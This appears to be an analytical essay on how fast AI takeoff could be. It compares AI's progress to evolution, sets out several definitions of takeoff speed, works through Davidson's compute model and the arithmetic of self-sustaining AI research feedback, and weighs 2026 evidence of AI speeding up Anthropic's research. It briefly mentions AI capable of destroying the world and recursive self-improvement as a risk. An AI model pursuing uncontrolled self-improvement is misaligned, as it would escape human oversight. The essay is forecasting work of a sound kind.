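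Taken together, these series put the crossing at a few years, with some stretches near the top taking only months. Chess took 49 years, and much of the difference is probably due to slower growth in computing power. If the computers that ran chess programs doubled in power every two years, their power grew by 7.4 orders of magnitude during the crossing. Effective compute for the largest AI models has been growing 10.7-fold a year, which produces the same gain in a little over seven years. Chess programmers also improved their algorithms, and counting those gains would lengthen the seven years somewhat. The decades in Grace's data are therefore a poor guide to how long a crossing takes now, though crossings would take longer again if the growth in computing slowed.

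## What AI's past pace says about the speed of takeoff

Forecasting takeoff from AI's past pace assumes that the pace will continue beyond the levels AI has already reached. Scott Alexander gives the simplest forecast of this kind in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), his account of their debate. He starts the history of minds 500 million years ago and the history of AI in the mid-1950s, when the Dartmouth conference gave the field its name. If AI's seventy years correspond to those 500 million, AI has moved about seven million times faster than evolution. AI would then take about one year to cover the roughly seven million years of evolution since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Alexander calls the comparison forced, though the result is close to the ten months calculated from the mouse and chimpanzee splits.

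People in this debate mean different things by speed. Even if they agree that AI would take only a year to go from the chimpanzee level to the human level, they can still disagree about whether that takeoff is fast.

### Three ways to measure takeoff

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. By that standard, a one-year step is moderate.

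By another definition, a takeoff is fast only if AI improves much more in a year than you would expect from the earlier trend, however steep that trend was. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. People would experience this as a sudden change, although the rate of improvement was the same throughout.

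Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 20 to 25 years, and doubling in four would mean growth of 19% a year. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson compared successive doublings of world output since 5000 BC. The biggest speedup he found was in the nineteenth century, when the doubling time fell from 223 years to 83, a ratio of 2.7. He treats a ratio of four or more as a fast takeoff. The last time that may have happened was around the invention of farming.

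These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same history. Suppose people produce 100 units every year, while AI's output starts at a tenth of a unit and grows tenfold each year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

AI catches up with all human workers in three years, which is a moderate speed in calendar time. Its output stays exactly on trend, so there is no break. On Christiano's test, however, the takeoff is fast, because the economy's first one-year doubling begins just after year 2, when it has grown by only an eighth. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes this pattern, in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on output until it is close to transforming the economy.

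If AI's output tripled each year instead, Christiano's test would narrowly come out the other way. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI and people each produced 100 units. Over the previous four years, total output would have risen from 101 to 200, just short of doubling. Even slight growth in what people produce would complete the four-year doubling.

AI can also improve quickly but affect the economy slowly. In Davidson's example, regulations and safety concerns keep capable AI out of most workplaces and ease over several decades. Physical shortages could have a similar effect. In his model, if machines, buildings and technology stay as they are, even unlimited thinking by AI raises output only about fourfold. Yudkowsky distrusts the economic test partly because governments might still be deciding whether to allow self-driving cars when someone builds an AI that can destroy the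 world, and such an AI wouldn't need their approval.

### Reasons to expect the pace to continue

The main argument for expecting AI's past pace to continue is that engineers search for better designs far faster than evolution does, and that this advantage doesn't shrink when AI reaches the human level. A useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread, whereas developers can put an improvement into every copy of a model at the next training run.

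AI has also met no obvious barrier so far. Chess programs improved at nearly the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives similar evidence for language models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Scores have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If models passed ordinary people without leaving that line, there is no obvious reason for them to leave it at the level of exceptional people.

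This argument supports a takeoff that is short in calendar time. It doesn't support a break from trend, because steady past progress is mild evidence that progress will stay steady.

Yudkowsky expects a break for another reason. He argues that important inventions often work only once someone finds the missing idea. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than enlarging one that couldn't. Alexander suggests that language models might behave like primate brains, where similar increases in size had very unequal results. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Further hundredfold increases might each bring modest improvements until one brings a far larger gain.

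Christiano prefers the examples of ships, computers and chess engines, which improved gradually. Alexander thinks one can get almost any forecast by choosing the right comparison, and the debate persuaded him to put less weight on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. I agree, because we can't tell from either list of inventions which kind AI is.

### What the past pace depended on

AI's rapid progress has relied on inputs that have grown every year but may not keep growing. Training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year. Outside investors pay for much of this growth. Companies growing at that rate could eventually run short of chips, electricity or money. Local opposition is already an obstacle, having stopped at least 20 American data-centre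 projects in the first three months of 2026.

Effective compute is growing an estimated 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate models should gain about 15 index points a year. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, the rate used in that estimate, models would gain about seven points a year.

Progress might slow even more than that, because some evidence suggests that better algorithms help most in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improved algorithm has no effect until developers have enough computing power to use it. In that case, if computing power stays fixed, AI ability eventually stops rising even if algorithms keep improving.

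Data may also limit progress. Ruthenis blamed slow progress within the human range on the shortage of text by brilliant people. Above that range there is no text to learn from, because nobody has written down what a far more intelligent mind would know. A system above the human level would have to learn mainly by practice, which is hard to arrange where a computer can't check the answers. Some researchers argue that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has been progress in data.

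AI's speed through the sub-human range therefore partly reflects how quickly developers could use knowledge that people already had. It is weak evidence about how fast AI can progress beyond that knowledge.

### Davidson's model

Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do 100%, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year. His model separates the distance between the two levels, measured in effective compute, from how fast AI will cover it.

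He uses brain size as evidence that the distance from AI that can do 20% of human tasks to AI that can do 100% may be short. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could do fewer than 20% of human tasks even with evolution selecting them for it, a model might need to become only three times larger to cover that distance. Developers usually increase a model's training data in proportion to its size, so this would take roughly ten times as much training compute (3 × 3).

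Davidson thinks even less might be enough. Humans spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do, while the larger model gets three times as much data. He also extrapolates from differences among people, where a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. By the same pattern, a brain three times as large would go with about 60 more. This goes far beyond the 1.4-fold range of brain sizes among the 46 men in Alexander's sample.

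Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, not ten. The comparisons with brains don't account for AI's uneven abilities, which might let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson notes that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in farming, yet those machines didn't bring anyone close to automating everything.

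Each entry in the table is one of three possible distances divided by one of three growth rates. The largest distance, a factor of a billion, is near the top of the range Davidson considers.

| Increase needed in effective compute | At fivefold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth | At 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.0 years |
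| 1 billion-fold | 12.9 years | 8.7 years | 4.5 years |

Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly 100-fold, as investment rises and AI takes over some of the research. In 2023 he estimated a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and a 20% chance of more than ten. He calls these numbers unstable. They assume that human-level AI would need about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If it needed only 10³¹, he would raise the chance of a takeoff under a year to 40%.

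In this model, the expected length of takeoff depends heavily on the brain comparison. Someone who trusts the comparison fully would use the first row of the table and expect takeoff to last about a year at recent growth rates. Someone who thinks AI's uneven abilities make it misleading would use a lower row and expect several years, even with the same forecast of computing power. Neither estimate requires a sudden jump. Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff of under a year at about 15% even if progress is continuous.

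### When AI does the research

People have done most AI research so far. If AI does more of that research itself, progress could be faster than the past trend, because AI would speed up the development of more capable AI. In Davidson's model, this shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Human engineers took about a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, and it would be strange to expect the faster minds to take just as long. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the speed-up should build gradually. He may be right, but the build-up could still be over within a few years.

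Whether AI's help with research produces a lasting acceleration depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

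The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the link between training compute and scores. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, which means that each extra point a model scores has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

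One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point comes from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The three terms then multiply to about 0.6, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. The engineers probably overstated the benefit, and a twofold gain would bring the product to about 0.3.

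This verdict depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the full set of methods behind AI models improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But the return could also be lower, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

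Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on one process and half on another, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for the first. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the second process, which AI may be unable to improve. Human work can limit progress too. The Decoder reported that code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. It is also possible that AI will improve rapidly at research tasks with clear scores but only slowly at most other work.

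*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed one for improvements to build on each other. In its model, this threshold need not fall at the human level or any other particular level of ability. The model also allows research to become more productive, and progress faster, without changing the reproduction number. AI could therefore have advanced quickly from the mouse level to the human level with a reproduction number well below one, so we can't infer from its speed so far whether its progress will become self-amplifying.

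### Measurements in 2026

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet design its own successor. In September the company reported that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

A stronger sign of acceleration came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to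 October 2025.

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. Its researchers' best guess was that AI itself caused much of it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in September. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.5 times as fast.

The estimate warrants caution. Chan and Huamani report that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. The acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, making the recent gains look larger. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating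 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

McCandlish also said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though METR thought the pace could increase further. Even if the pace really had doubled, that wouldn't show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because the pace might stop rising if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

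In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, whereas output has to grow 19% a year to double in four years. By late 2026, AI may have broken from its earlier trend on benchmarks, but neither of the doublings in Christiano's test had begun.

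### How much a fast crossing should count

Bayes' rule shows how much the sub-human crossing should change a forecast. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a fast and a slow takeoff, then learns that AI passed through the animal-like range in years instead of millions of years. They think this had a 90% chance of happening if takeoff will be fast, and a 70% chance if it will be slow, because engineers work faster than evolution in both cases. The updated chance of a fast takeoff is:

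(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

Alexander reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Someone who started at that probability would move to 39%. The 90% and 70% are only illustrations. The size of the update depends on their ratio, about 1.3. Moving from even odds to 90% would require a ratio of nine.

The same growth in spending, computing power and data produced AI's steps from mouse to monkey, monkey to ape and ape to human, so a forecaster who had already counted one would learn little from the others. Treating them as three independent updates of this size would bring the forecast to 68%, which would overstate the evidence.

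METR's finding is somewhat more informative. We would expect the pace to double early in a fast takeoff, but it would also double in many slow ones. If the probability of a doubling is 80% under a fast takeoff and 50% under a slow one, the forecast for a fast takeoff rises from 56% to 67%. The redacted evidence and the limit to well-specified tasks are reasons to make the update smaller.

A much better test would be to hold a company's staff and computing power fixed for a year and see whether its pace of progress kept rising. If a continued rise had a 60% chance under a fast takeoff and a 10% chance under a slow one, observing it would raise the forecast probability of a fast takeoff from 56% to about 89%. No company is likely to run this experiment voluntarily, so Cunningham and colleagues propose easier ones. Companies could randomly give some research teams a more capable model and measure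 how much more they achieve. They could publish how they split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A gain of 25% per index point would make a fast takeoff much more likely, while a gain that stayed near 9% as models improved would do the same for a slow one.

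A four-year doubling of world output would settle Christiano's test in favour of a slow takeoff. But Davidson warns that such economic effects may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities.
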